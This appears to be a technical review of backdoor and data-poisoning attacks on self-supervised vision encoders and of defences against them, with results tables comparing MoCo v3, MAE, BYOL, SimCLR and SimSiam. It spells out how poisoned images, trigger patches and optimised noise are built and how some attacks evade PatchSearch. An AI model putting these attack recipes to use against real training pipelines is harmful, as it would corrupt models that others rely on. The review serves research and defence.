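| Encoder | Training on clean labels | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on triggered images | FP on triggered images | ASR |
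|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | Linear probe, 1% of labels | 70.6% | 46.9% | 1,709 | 34.5% |
| MoCo v3 | Fine-tuning, 1% of labels | 72.2% | 63.3% | 686 | 13.9% |
| MAE | Fine-tuning, 1% of labels | 65.7% | 53.8% | 98 | 2.0% |
| MAE | Fine-tuning, 10% of labels | 84.0% | 75.6% | 40 | 0.8% |

Fine-tuning removed 1,023 of MoCo v3's 1,709 false positives, or 60%. Anyone who compared a linear probe of MoCo v3 with a fine-tuned MAE, as the 2022 test did with MoCo v2, would find a ratio of about 17.5. That ratio splits into two parts:

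$$\frac{1709}{98} = \frac{1709}{686} \times \frac{686}{98} \approx 2.5 \times 7.0$$

The factor of 2.5 comes from the evaluation. The factor of 7 remains when both encoders are fine-tuned, and it combines the effects of pretraining and any other differences between them.

Fine-tuning also didn't make MoCo v3 safe. The backdoor still worked after fine-tuning, with 686 false positives on triggered images, compared with an average of 27 for a clean MoCo v3 encoder with a linear probe. In the CTRL experiments on SimCLR, fine-tuning removed even less of the backdoor.

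The comparison lacks a result for MAE with a linear probe, so nobody can tell how many of MAE's false positives fine-tuning removed, if any.

### Accuracy on triggered images

MAE looks worse when measured by accuracy on triggered images instead. After fine-tuning on 1% of the labels, it classified 53.8% of them correctly, compared with 63.3% for the poisoned MoCo v3. The trigger lowered MAE's accuracy by 11.9 points and MoCo v3's by 8.9.

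Most of MAE's drop in accuracy probably has nothing to do with poisoning. In Saha and colleagues' experiments, a clean MAE encoder lost about nine points when the square covered part of the picture, almost the same as a poisoned one. Covering part of a picture seems to hurt MAE's accuracy when few labels are used. The resulting errors are spread over many classes, so they are of little use to an attacker who wants one particular class. The false-positive count is therefore the better measure of the backdoor here.

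### What was still unequal

| | MoCo v3 | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Target categories in the average | 10 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning epochs | 30 | 90 |
| Features passed to the classifier | Class token | Pooled patch features |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after fine-tuning on 1% of labels | 72.2% | 65.7% |

The MAE average covers only the Rottweiler, tabby cat, ambulance and laptop categories. Tejankar and colleagues list MoCo v3's linear-probe results for each category, so we can check whether these four are unusual. MoCo v3 averages 1,672 false positives on them and 1,709 on all ten, a difference of 2%. The two averages are this close partly by luck, because MoCo v3's averages on other sets of four range from 970 to 2,417.

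Only Saha and colleagues report MAE results by category. Their MAE encoders averaged 68 false positives on the same four categories and 82 on all ten. The difference is mainly due to the gas mask, MAE's worst case, which is not among the four. Scaling MAE's 98 up in the same proportion gives about 118, which would reduce the ratio from seven to just under six, so the choice of categories explains little of the gap.

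The difference in fine-tuning epochs could matter much more. Fine-tuning on clean images for 30 epochs removed 60% of MoCo v3's false positives, while MAE was fine-tuned for 90 epochs. If each further 30 epochs removed another 60%, MoCo v3 would keep $0.4^3$, or 6.4%, of its original false positives after 90 epochs. That is about 110, almost the same as MAE's count.

The difference in fine-tuning epochs could in principle account for most of the gap, but this calculation rests on an extreme assumption. A 90-epoch run is not equivalent to three 30-epoch runs, and whatever survives the first 30 epochs may be the part of the backdoor that is hardest to remove. Fine-tuning MoCo v3 for 90 epochs would show how much of the gap the difference explains, and would take little compute.

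Shen and colleagues did not use fine-tuning, and their results with a single square were still weak, which suggests that MAE's resistance doesn't come from fine-tuning alone. But they pretrained their encoders on far less data, so their figures can't fill the missing entry.

**Features.** A Vision Transformer produces one feature vector for each patch and another, the class token, that collects information about the whole image. The classifier on MoCo v3 used the class token, while the one on MAE pooled the features of all patches, the default in MAE's code. The trigger touches only about 8% of the patches, so pooling may dilute it, whereas the class token can draw most of its information from those patches. The amount of dilution depends on how much the trigger has influenced the features of other patches, which the team didn't measure.

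MAE's features were less useful with few labels, and weak features can keep false positives low even in a model that doesn't resist the attack. If weak features explained MAE's low count, the count should have risen with accuracy. When the team used 10% of the labels instead of 1%, accuracy rose to 84.0% but false positives fell from 98 to 40. However, the larger labeled set also meant about ten times as many weight updates in the same number of epochs, which may have removed more of the backdoor. The team didn't fine-tune the poisoned MoCo v3 on 10% of the labels, so the two methods can't be compared at that level.

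Pretraining also differed in length. The team trained MoCo v3 for 200 epochs. For MAE, they kept the defaults of the published code and changed only how they formed the batches. Both methods used an effective batch size of 1,024 images.

### The earlier MAE result repeats

Saha and colleagues had fine-tuned MAE with mixup, cutmix and random erasing, which could themselves have weakened the trigger's influence. Tejankar and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their poisoned MAE encoders with and without these augmentations. MAE averaged 63 false positives on the four categories with them and 98 without.

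The strong augmentations therefore reduced the attack's measured effect by about a third, but MAE's count was low with or without them. They also lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 63.1%, so the team left them out of the main comparison.

The figure of 63 is close to the average of 68 for Saha and colleagues' encoders on the same categories. MAE's low count is therefore reproducible in this setup, although the two teams share two members and much of their code.

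### Architecture within one family

Tejankar and colleagues also repeated the earlier MoCo v2 and BYOL experiments on a ResNet-18, using Saha and colleagues' pretraining code. Including MoCo v3, they tested three encoders under the same attack, all with linear probes on 1% of the labels. In the table, arrows point from the 2022 results to the 2023 results.

| Target category | MoCo v2, ResNet-18 | BYOL, ResNet-18 | MoCo v3, ViT-B |
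|---|---|---|---|
| Rottweiler | 458 → 1,094 | 966 → 1,927 | 1,412 |
| Tabby cat | 1,480 → 1,902 | 1,869 → 2,338 | 2,355 |
| Ambulance | 103 → 103 | 916 → 896 | 749 |
| Pickup truck | 96 → 115 | 378 → 1,431 | 805 |
| Laptop | 525 → 466 | 1,823 → 356 | 2,172 |
| Goose | 352 → 194 | 2,635 → 3,391 | 1,693 |
| Pirate ship | 466 → 573 | 1,045 → 2,439 | 916 |
| Gas mask | 235 → 561 | 3,682 → 2,722 | 2,558 |
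| Vacuum cleaner | 243 → 424 | 289 → 3,210 | 1,847 |
| American lobster | 653 → 1,599 | 820 → 2,087 | 2,582 |
| Average | 461 → 703 | 1,442 → 2,080 | 1,709 |

MoCo v3 had more false positives than the repeated MoCo v2 in every category, and 2.4 times as many on average. Both methods are contrastive, so a contrastive loss doesn't by itself determine how vulnerable an encoder is. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, because MoCo v3 also changed the negatives and added a predictor.

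The 2022 comparison of MAE with MoCo v2 had mismatches in architecture and fine-tuning, which affected the count in opposite directions. Moving from MoCo v2 on a ResNet-18 to MoCo v3 on a ViT-B raises the count from 703 to 1,709, and fine-tuning then lowers it to 686. The original comparison gave roughly the right ratio only because these two effects happened to nearly cancel.

The poison rate also affects MoCo v2 and MoCo v3 differently. When the attacker poisons the whole target category instead of half, MoCo v3's average count rises to 2,536, about 1.5 times its count at the lower rate. In Saha and colleagues' experiments, the same increase multiplied MoCo v2's count by 3.7. MoCo v3 had evidently already learned much of the backdoor at the lower rate.

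### What the repeated runs show about noise

The averages for MoCo v2 and BYOL both rose by about half between the two studies. Tejankar and colleagues don't explain the increase. They trained five classifiers for each encoder, on different random samples of the labels, and averaged the results. This reduces noise from the classifier but not from pretraining, because they pretrained each encoder only once.

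Individual categories changed far more, especially with BYOL, whose count rose elevenfold for the vacuum cleaner and fell to a fifth for the laptop. MoCo v2 was steadier. In both 2022 and 2023, the tabby cat had the highest count and the ambulance and pickup truck had the two lowest. A result for one category and one encoder is therefore weak evidence about a method, especially BYOL.

BYOL's laptop result is another case in which false positives understate the damage. Accuracy on triggered images fell to 16.1%, compared with 60.4% for a clean encoder, but only 356 images were misclassified as laptops. The trigger disrupted the features of nearly every image without moving most of them to the target category.

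When the experiment was repeated in 2023, BYOL had 3.0 times as many false positives as MoCo v2, close to the 3.1 times found in 2022. It had more in nine of the ten categories, with laptop as the exception. The 2023 team trained the classifiers for both methods in the same way, so BYOL's longer classifier training in 2022 can't explain the gap. Differences in the optimizer and batch size used in pretraining still could.

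### How the backdoor develops during training

The team also evaluated two poisoned BYOL encoders every 20 epochs. Accuracy here is on ordinary images.

| Epoch | Rottweiler: accuracy | Rottweiler: FP | Ambulance: accuracy | Ambulance: FP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27.2% | 73 | 26.9% | 68 |
| 40 | 43.6% | 392 | 43.3% | 66 |
| 60 | 53.1% | 3,145 | 53.0% | 285 |
| 80 | 58.3% | 1,787 | 58.0% | 262 |
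| 100 | 60.9% | 2,690 | 61.4% | 1,042 |
| 120 | 62.9% | 2,118 | 63.1% | 804 |
| 140 | 64.2% | 1,675 | 64.6% | 909 |
| 160 | 65.8% | 1,420 | 66.1% | 705 |
| 180 | 66.3% | 1,896 | 66.9% | 801 |
| 200 | 66.4% | 1,927 | 66.8% | 896 |

The backdoor appears only after the encoder has learned something about ordinary images. After 20 epochs, both encoders had about as many false positives on triggered images as on ordinary ones. The Rottweiler count jumped eightfold between epochs 40 and 60, while the ambulance count didn't reach its later level until epoch 100.

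Accuracy rose steadily from then on, but the number of false positives did not. Within a single training run, with the same poisons, the Rottweiler encoder had more than twice as many false positives at epoch 60 as at epoch 160. A twofold difference between two methods could therefore be due solely to the epoch at which training stopped.

These results also make the low counts for Jigsaw and RotNet, which have about 20% accuracy, weaker evidence of resistance. BYOL is highly vulnerable, yet it shows almost no backdoor at 27% accuracy, and almost none for the ambulance at 43%.

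The team didn't publish checkpoints for MAE, so it is unknown whether MAE was in a similar early phase. It reached 84.0% accuracy after fine-tuning on 10% of the labels, which suggests that its features were well developed, but part of that accuracy comes from the fine-tuning itself.

### Filtering the data and keeping MoCo v3

MAE resists poisoning, but Tejankar and colleagues report that a user can get a more accurate encoder, with even fewer false positives, by defending MoCo v3 with PatchSearch. PatchSearch first pretrains an encoder on the poisoned data and sorts the training images into 1,000 clusters by their features. For each image in a sample, it cuts out the region that most influences the cluster assignment and pastes it onto 1,000 other images. If many of them move to the first image's cluster, the region behaves like a trigger. PatchSearch gradually narrows the search to the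 most suspicious clusters, then trains a small classifier on the 20 most trigger-like regions to remove poisoned images from the whole dataset. The user then pretrains again on the remaining images.

At a 0.5% poison rate, the filter found 98.8% of the poisoned images in the MoCo v3 training data. Slightly more than half of the roughly 1,570 images it removed were clean, a small loss from a dataset of 127,000. After filtering, the linear probe's false positives fell from 1,709 to 40. Adding i-CutMix, which pastes pieces of other images into each training image, lowered them to 19.

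The team then fine-tuned this defended MoCo v3 and compared it with the undefended MAE on the same four categories:

| Labels | Encoder | Accuracy on ordinary images | FP on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | MAE, undefended | 65.7% | 98 |
| 1% | MoCo v3, defended | 78.2% | 17 |
| 10% | MAE, undefended | 84.0% | 40 |
| 10% | MoCo v3, defended | 84.9% | 11 |

With few labels, the defended MoCo v3 was 12.5 points more accurate than MAE. About half of this advantage comes from the defense, since image mixing also improves the features. Without the defense, MoCo v3 reached 72.2%. With 10% of the labels, the accuracy gap almost disappears.

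The same pattern holds for the official MAE and MoCo v3 models, which were pretrained on the full ImageNet without poisons, so MAE's disadvantage with few labels is not specific to the poisoned experiments. When both were fine-tuned on 1% of the labels, MoCo v3 led by 64.5% to 51.5%. With 10% of the labels its lead was about one point, and with all of them MAE was half a point ahead.

This is a good argument for MoCo v3 if the user has few labels and expects small square triggers. It doesn't show which method is more vulnerable, because only one of the two had a defense. The user could instead filter the data with MoCo v3 and then pretrain MAE on the cleaned set, but the team didn't test that combination.

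The filter also needs an encoder that has learned the backdoor. With BYOL and MoCo v3, more than 95% of the 20 most suspicious images were poisoned, but with MoCo v2 only 52.5% were, so the team used MoCo v3 to clean MoCo v2's data. MAE would probably make a poor detector too, because its backdoor is weaker. A user who prefers MAE would have to pretrain a second, more vulnerable encoder to find the poison.

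PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the main object, and later attacks have evaded it. Against the attack in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, it found only about half of the poisoned images, and the ASR stayed at 61.0% on MoCo v2 and 77.1% on SimSiam. A defended two-view encoder therefore isn't reliably safer than an undefended MAE, whose response to that attack is unknown.

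### Later use of the setup

Later defense research has reused the MoCo v3 part of this experiment. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) trains its poisoned encoders with MoCo v3 on a ViT-B, using the same trigger size and poison rates on ImageNet-100, and adds STL-10 as a second dataset. It starts from the vulnerable encoder and looks for a better way to find the poisoned images. Repeating the MAE comparison would need equal fine-tuning for both methods, all ten categories and several pretraining runs per method.

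## Poisoning without a trigger, 2021–2024

The ranking of methods by vulnerability to backdoors doesn't hold for the other two aims of poisoning, which are to lower overall accuracy and to get one chosen picture misclassified. RotNet hardly acquired a backdoor in Saha and colleagues' test, but it learned poor features when an attacker perturbed its training images. BYOL had the most false positives in the backdoor test, yet it kept more accuracy than SimCLR under one accuracy-lowering attack and less under another. There is less evidence on chosen pictures, because the main attack of this kind has results only for SimCLR and MoCo.

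### Rotation prediction

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) borrowed the attacks in *Better Safe Than Sorry* from supervised learning. These attacks add a faint perturbation to each training image, chosen according to its label, so the network can predict the label from the perturbation and ignore the picture. In rotation prediction, the labels are the four angles, so a perturbation matched to each angle lets the network predict the angle in the same way.

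The team perturbed the CIFAR-10 images used to train a ResNet-18 on rotation prediction, then trained a simple classifier on its features with clean labeled images. They report that the attacks largely hijacked the rotation task and left the features poorly suited to classification. Adversarial training, which trains the network on worst-case small changes to each image, substantially improved accuracy.

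This is compatible with RotNet's low false-positive count, because an attacker can lower accuracy without moving images toward one particular class. The attacker only has to create an easier way for the network to solve its training task, so any method with such a shortcut is vulnerable.

### Making two views easy to match

Perturbations that give away the class label barely affect methods that compare two views. One such attack, called unlearnable examples, reduced the accuracy of a network trained with labels to 19.9% on CIFAR-10 but left SimCLR with 91.3%, half a point below its clean result. These figures come from He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*. (Hao He, the first author, is not the Kaiming He of MoCo and MAE.) Their own attack, Contrastive Poisoning, targets the two-view loss directly:

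$$\min_{\theta,\;\delta:\,\lVert\delta(x)\rVert_\infty \le 8/255} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta;\; x+\delta(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\delta(x)$ is the perturbation of image $x$, which may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of SimCLR, MoCo or BYOL. The attacker alternates between training an encoder $f_\theta$ and adjusting the perturbations, and both steps lower the loss. The perturbations do this by making the two views easy to match, which harms the victim because the encoder can match them without learning much about what the picture shows. The attacker computes gradients through the augmentations so that the noise still works after crops and color changes.

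He and colleagues checked this on a poisoned SimCLR encoder. Two views of a poisoned image had almost identical features, while the cosine distance between two views of a clean image could be as large as one. The encoder had learned to match the noise and could not reliably match clean images.

The attack has two versions. The per-image version computes separate noise for each image and needs no labels. The per-class version adds the same pattern to every image in a class, so the attacker has to know the labels.

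### The accuracy that remains

The team poisoned every training image, pretrained a ResNet-18 with each method, and trained a linear classifier on clean labeled data. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy after poisoning. The second column gives the method whose loss the attacker used to compute the noise.

| Noise | Made with | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
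| Random, same size | – | 90.4% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| Per image | SimCLR | 44.9% | 82.0% | 85.4% |
| Per image | MoCo v2 | 54.9% | 55.1% | 71.1% |
| Per image | BYOL | 65.1% | 64.2% | 59.6% |
| Per class | SimCLR | 68.0% | 68.4% | 67.2% |
| Per class | MoCo v2 | 60.9% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Per class | BYOL | 60.7% | 61.8% | 56.9% |

When an attacker knows the victim's method and uses per-image noise, accuracy falls the most for SimCLR, to 44.9%, and the least for BYOL, to 59.6%. The order is the same on CIFAR-100, where accuracy falls to 19.9% for SimCLR, 21.8% for MoCo v2 and 41.9% for BYOL. He et al. attribute the difference to the momentum encoder in MoCo and BYOL, because the noise has to make two views match after they pass through two different networks.

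With per-class noise, however, the order on CIFAR-10 reverses, and BYOL loses the most accuracy. The results also depend on how well the attacker optimizes the noise. Per-image noise computed for BYOL without sending gradients through the momentum encoder left BYOL with 79.9% accuracy, while noise computed with those gradients left it with 59.6%. This 20-point difference is larger than the 15-point gap between SimCLR and BYOL. Some of BYOL's apparent resistance may therefore be due to the attack being harder to optimize.

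Comparing the methods within a row of the table avoids this problem, because all three then receive the same poisoned images. No method is consistently the most robust in these comparisons. With per-class noise, their accuracies are within five points of each other, and BYOL's is slightly the lowest each time. With per-image noise, BYOL keeps by far the most accuracy against noise generated with MoCo, but the least against noise generated with BYOL.

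Per-image noise also transfers unevenly between methods. Noise made with SimCLR leaves MoCo v2 with 82.0% accuracy, while noise made with MoCo v2 harms SimCLR as much as MoCo v2 itself. Perhaps noise made using both an encoder and its slow average, the momentum encoder, is less specific to one network. Consistent with this, including the momentum encoder's gradients also made MoCo's noise more harmful to SimCLR, lowering SimCLR's accuracy from 65.9% to 54.9%.

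### How many images the attacker has to alter

Backdoor experiments alter about 1% of the data. Contrastive Poisoning needs almost all of it, as these results for SimCLR with per-image noise show:

| Share of CIFAR-10 poisoned | 100% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after training on all images | 44.9% | 59.1% | 72.2% | 83.7% | 88.1% | 89.6% |
| Accuracy after training on the clean images only | – | 70.6% | 78.6% | 85.2% | 87.9% | 89.5% |

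When 90% of the images are poisoned, the encoder is 11.5 points less accurate than it would be if they were left out. At 50%, including them is little worse than leaving them out, and at 20% they make no clear difference. Someone who adds a few pictures to a web crawl therefore can't lower accuracy this way. The attack suits a dataset owner who wants to publish pictures but prevent others from training on them, and most of this literature presents it that way.

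### SimSiam and the momentum encoder

SimSiam has neither negatives nor a momentum encoder, so comparing it with SimCLR and MoCo helps separate the effects of the two. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*. They reran Contrastive Poisoning and tested their own attack, TUE, which also groups the noise by class so that it harms training with labels. The table shows accuracy after poisoning.

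| Dataset | Attack | SimCLR | MoCo | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 90.0% | 89.9% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive Poisoning | 47.8% | 44.2% | 30.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | TUE | 52.4% | 63.4% | 35.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 63.7% | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Contrastive Poisoning | 16.7% | 18.7% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | TUE | 19.5% | 23.6% | 6.2% |

SimSiam loses the most accuracy in all four attacks, 12 to 17 points more than the next most damaged method. BYOL, which is also non-contrastive, kept the most accuracy against per-image noise in the earlier study, so non-contrastive methods aren't uniformly vulnerable in these results. A plausible reason is that BYOL has a momentum encoder and SimSiam doesn't.

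The evidence for MoCo is less consistent. It keeps more accuracy than SimCLR in three of the four attacks, but in the rerun of Contrastive Poisoning on CIFAR-10 it keeps 3.6 points less than SimCLR, the opposite of the original result. For TUE, Ren and colleagues also computed new noise with each victim's own method, so SimSiam may simply be the easiest method to optimize against. Ruling this out would require testing all the methods on the same noise.

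Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, tested SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam to find noise that works on all four and on training with labels. They computed the noise on a network trained with labels and the strong augmentations of contrastive learning. With this change, unlearnable examples, which had been harmless to SimCLR, lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 38.9 points.

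Their study also supports the matching explanation. Across 16 attacks on SimCLR, they measured how much better the encoder matched two views of a poisoned image than two views of a clean one. Accuracy was lower when this gap was larger, with a correlation of −0.82. A similar gap in how widely the features spread out had a correlation of −0.88 with accuracy, so poor matching may not be the only problem.

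Accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because Wang and colleagues train the final classifier on poisoned images, whereas He and colleagues use clean ones. For adversarial poisoning, another attack designed for training with labels, He and colleagues report that SimCLR kept 81.5% accuracy, while Wang and colleagues' later study reports 48.4% and 41.5% for two versions. A classifier trained on poisoned features can learn to rely on the noise, which is absent from the test images. Some of the lower accuracy in the later study may therefore come from the classifier rather than from damage to the encoder.

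### Misclassifying a chosen picture

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) is designed to make a classifier assign one particular photograph to a wrong class chosen by the attacker. The attacker joins the photograph, side by side or one above the other, to a picture from that class. When a two-view method crops the combined image, one crop can contain mostly the photograph and the other mostly the second picture. The loss then pulls their features together.

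This is close to the cropping explanation that Saha and colleagues first proposed for backdoors, but here the attacker designs the images to exploit cropping. In the standard experiment, the combined images made up 1% of the pretraining data, and the attacker used 50 different pictures of the desired class. The team pretrained a ResNet-18 and trained classifiers for three other tasks: everyday objects (STL-10), faces with and without masks, and satellite images. Each entry in the table comes from ten trials, each with one target photograph.

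| Pretraining data | SimCLR, objects | SimCLR, masks | SimCLR, satellite | MoCo, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The comparison covers only two pretraining methods, SimCLR and MoCo, both of which are contrastive. They differ by two trials in one direction and one in the other, which is too little to rank them. The attack's effect on BYOL and SimSiam, which are non-contrastive but also match random crops, is unknown.

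Two measurements support the intended mechanism. The attack raised the average cosine similarity between the target photograph and pictures of the desired class from 0.18 to 0.69. When the team pretrained SimCLR without random cropping, the attack succeeded in only one of ten trials on each pretraining dataset. Even that one success could be an ordinary mistake. Removing cropping lowered the object classifier's accuracy from 71.5% to 39.1% after pretraining on CIFAR-10, and if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would choose the attacker's class in about 7% of cases. The drop in accuracy also makes removing cropping an impractical defense.

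Liu and colleagues extended the method to backdoors by joining a picture containing a trigger to a clean picture of the target class. With SimCLR, 96.5% of test images with the trigger were then classified as the target class. In Saha and colleagues' one-view experiment, putting the trigger in only one crop of each pair produced almost no backdoor. The results are consistent because the combined images also yield pairs with the trigger in both crops. The halves of a combined image also come from unrelated pictures, so the encoder can't match them by shared content and ignore the trigger, which is the most reliable sign of what the other half contains.

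### Why these results don't predict what happens to MAE

A limited search found no accuracy-lowering attack on the pretraining data of MAE or another masked-image method. More recent work studies other settings. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) includes a test on SimCLR. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026), Wang, Ni and colleagues poison the labeled data used to fine-tune a pretrained network, not the pretraining data. None of the experiments described above included DINO, though both kinds of attack could in principle work on it because it matches crops of the same image.

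Even that much is uncertain for MAE. A two-view method can amplify a faint pattern until the features of both views match, but MAE has to match fixed pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of at most 8/255 contributes at most $(8/255)^2 \approx 0.001$ to the squared error of each value. MAE would still have to reconstruct the photograph to reach a low loss, however well it learned the noise.

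Masking doesn't guarantee protection, though. When He and colleagues cut a square covering a quarter of the area out of each image during SimCLR training, accuracy under per-image noise rose only from 44.9% to 47.7%. A defense that randomly drops a quarter of the pixels and fills them in again before training raised accuracy to 85.6%. MAE also fills in missing pixels, but its reconstruction targets still contain the noise, whereas this defense removes much of it before training starts.

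PoisonedEncoder's combined images also work mainly through crop matching, which MAE doesn't do. If MAE's single crop contains both halves of a combined image, about 24 patches remain visible in each half, so the network can usually reconstruct a hidden patch from its own half. The other half helps only a little, since the two pictures appear together in only a few poisoned images.

An attacker could instead design noise for the reconstruction loss. For example, faint noise in each patch might encode the colors of surrounding patches, so that MAE could fill in hidden areas without recognizing any objects. It would take an experiment to find out whether noise that weak can carry enough information and whether MAE would learn to use it.

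## What augmentations do to the trigger, 2022–2025

MAE differs from the two-view methods in its augmentations as well as its loss. It takes one crop of each picture and by default leaves the colors unchanged, while SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam take two crops and usually add color changes and blur. The two-view methods' vulnerability could therefore come from their augmentations rather than their loss.

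In several experiments, changing one augmentation within a single method had very large effects. On MoCo v2, changing only how far apart the two crops could be raised one attack's success rate (ASR) from under 1% to 84%. Augmentations explain much less of the differences between two-view methods, and those differences mostly shrink when an attacker fits the trigger to the whole training procedure.

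### One crop with the target, one with the trigger

In *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) proposed CorruptEncoder, an attack that relies on random cropping. Each poisoned picture shows an object from the target category and, apart from it, the trigger, both on an unrelated background. If one crop shows only the object and the other only the trigger, the loss pulls their features together.

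The team calculated how often this happens. For a crop of size $s$, let $p_1(s)$ be the probability that it lies entirely inside the object, and $p_2(s)$ the probability that it contains the whole trigger and no part of the object. If both crops have the same size, and all sizes up to the picture's shorter side $S$ are equally likely, the probability of such a pair is

$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

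When the team varied the size of the background, the measured ASR peaked where the formula puts the peak of $p$.

CorruptEncoder's main experiment used MoCo v2 to pretrain a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes at a poison rate of 0.5%. A linear classifier then sorted pictures from 100 other classes. CorruptEncoder reached an attack success rate of 89.9% with three pictures of the target category. Saha and colleagues' attack reached 14.3% in the same test with 650 such pictures. MoCo v2's low false-positive counts in earlier comparisons are therefore weak evidence of how it responds to a different attack.

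Zhang and colleagues then changed the augmentations but kept the poisons, the loss and the network the same. The last four rows of the table cover a defense they call localized cropping, which enlarges the first crop by a set fraction and takes the second crop from inside the enlarged region.

| Augmentations in MoCo v2 | Accuracy on ordinary images | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.2% | 89.9% |
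| Crops aimed at the main object | 62.1% | 90.8% |
| Random cropping only | 44.7% | 69.3% |
| Everything except random cropping | 31.1% | 2.0% |
| Second crop nearby, region enlarged by 10% | 55.7% | 0.8% |
| Region enlarged by 20% | 56.3% | 0.9% |
| Region enlarged by 30% | 58.5% | 17.1% |
| Region enlarged by 50% | 61.0% | 84.1% |

Without random cropping the attack failed completely, judging by the 2.2% ASR of a clean encoder trained the same way. But training without cropping also produced much worse features, which makes the result hard to interpret. The drop to 69.3% with cropping alone is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the less accurate classifier misclassified some of the target objects themselves.

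Localized cropping gives much clearer evidence. Increasing the enlargement from 20% to 50% raised accuracy by less than five points but the attack success rate by 83 points, a change too large for poor features to explain. The distance between the crops determined whether this backdoor formed.

The loss still matters, because a distant crop helps the attacker only if training matches it with the first crop. MAE also crops its images, but it takes only one crop of each, so there is no second crop to match.

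### Why the trigger in one view sometimes works

Saha and colleagues found that MoCo v2 learned almost no backdoor when the trigger appeared in only one view of each poisoned pair. CorruptEncoder seems to contradict this finding, but the two setups differ in what the views have in common.

In the one-view experiment, both crops came from the same picture, such as a photo of a Rottweiler, so the encoder could match them by the dog or the background and ignore the trigger. In CorruptEncoder's most useful pairs, one crop shows the trigger on unrelated scenery and the other shows the target object. The scenery changes from picture to picture, but each of the three objects appears in about 217 of the 650 poisoned pictures, always with the same trigger. The encoder can match these pairs most reliably by giving the trigger and the objects similar features.

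CorruptEncoder's random crops also produce some pairs with the trigger in both views, so its success doesn't prove that a trigger in only one view is enough. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* reports stronger evidence from an experiment in which the researchers controlled the training and chose the pairs directly. In each pair, one view came from an unrelated picture with the trigger and the other from a clean picture of the target category. The ASR matched that of an attacker who adds a separate loss term to pull triggered pictures toward the target.

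| | One-view experiment | CorruptEncoder | Chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| View with the trigger | Target-category picture | Unrelated scenery | Unrelated picture |
| Other view | Clean crop of the same picture | Target object | Clean picture of the target category |
| Shared content to match | Plenty | Little | Almost none |
| Pairs with the trigger in both views | None | Some | None |
| Result on triggered images | 52 false positives, about 1% ASR | 89.9% ASR | As high as with a loss designed for the attack |

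The results are therefore compatible. One-sided pairs can create a strong backdoor when the views share little else, but they fail when the encoder can match the views by their ordinary content. The third experiment also suggests that the contrastive loss itself doesn't prevent the attack if training supplies suitable pairs. But the experiment's formula gives the poisoned pairs as much weight as all the clean data, far more than they would have if an attacker controlled 0.5% of the images.

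Localized cropping could test this explanation further. Two nearby crops of a CorruptEncoder picture tend to show either the object or the trigger, so they don't link the two. In Saha and colleagues' pictures, the trigger sits on the target dog, so nearby crops would often show both. Localized cropping should therefore fail to stop that attack and might even strengthen it. Zhang and colleagues tested it only against CorruptEncoder and an extended version of CorruptEncoder.

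### Pasting pieces of other pictures

Mixing images also weakens the backdoor. Tejankar and colleagues combined PatchSearch with i-CutMix, which pastes part of one image onto another and weights the loss by area. If the pasted piece covers 30% of the mixed image, the loss gives 30% of its weight to matching the image the piece came from and 70% to matching the original.

Tejankar and colleagues varied i-CutMix on MoCo v3 with a ViT-B to find out which part of it weakens the attack. Rottweiler was the only target category, and the poison rate was 0.5%. In the last three rows of the table, the ordinary loss treats the altered picture as a view of the original.

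| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on triggered images | False positives on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 70.5% | 42.9% | 1,412 |
| i-CutMix, weighted loss | 75.6% | 70.5% | 268 |
| Pasted crops, ordinary loss | 71.4% | 68.7% | 104 |
| Pasted black boxes, ordinary loss | 71.5% | 42.3% | 1,333 |
| Pasted noise, ordinary loss | 70.5% | 46.7% | 1,480 |

Pasting real image content removed 93% of the false positives without changing the loss. The weighted loss accounts for most of the gain in accuracy but apparently not for the protection. The difference between 268 and 104 is less certain because it comes from one category, and repeated pretraining runs can differ by a factor of two or more.

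Covering parts of the image with black boxes or noise barely changed the count. The crops that i-CutMix pastes in also cover parts of the image, so i-CutMix can't work mainly by covering the trigger.

Tejankar and colleagues attribute the effect to local features, which depend on a small region. A pasted piece of a truck has recognizable features of its own, yet the encoder must still match the mixed picture to the original goose. It therefore has to use the whole picture and can't rely on one distinctive region. A black box has no competing content, so the encoder can easily ignore it.

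They found support for this in encoders trained without poison. They cut influential patches out of training pictures, pasted them into other pictures and counted how many of those pictures moved to the first picture's cluster. With i-CutMix, the highest counts in each category added up to 71.3% less for BYOL and 45.4% less for MoCo v3. This suggests that i-CutMix reduces the influence of small regions even when there is no trigger to learn.

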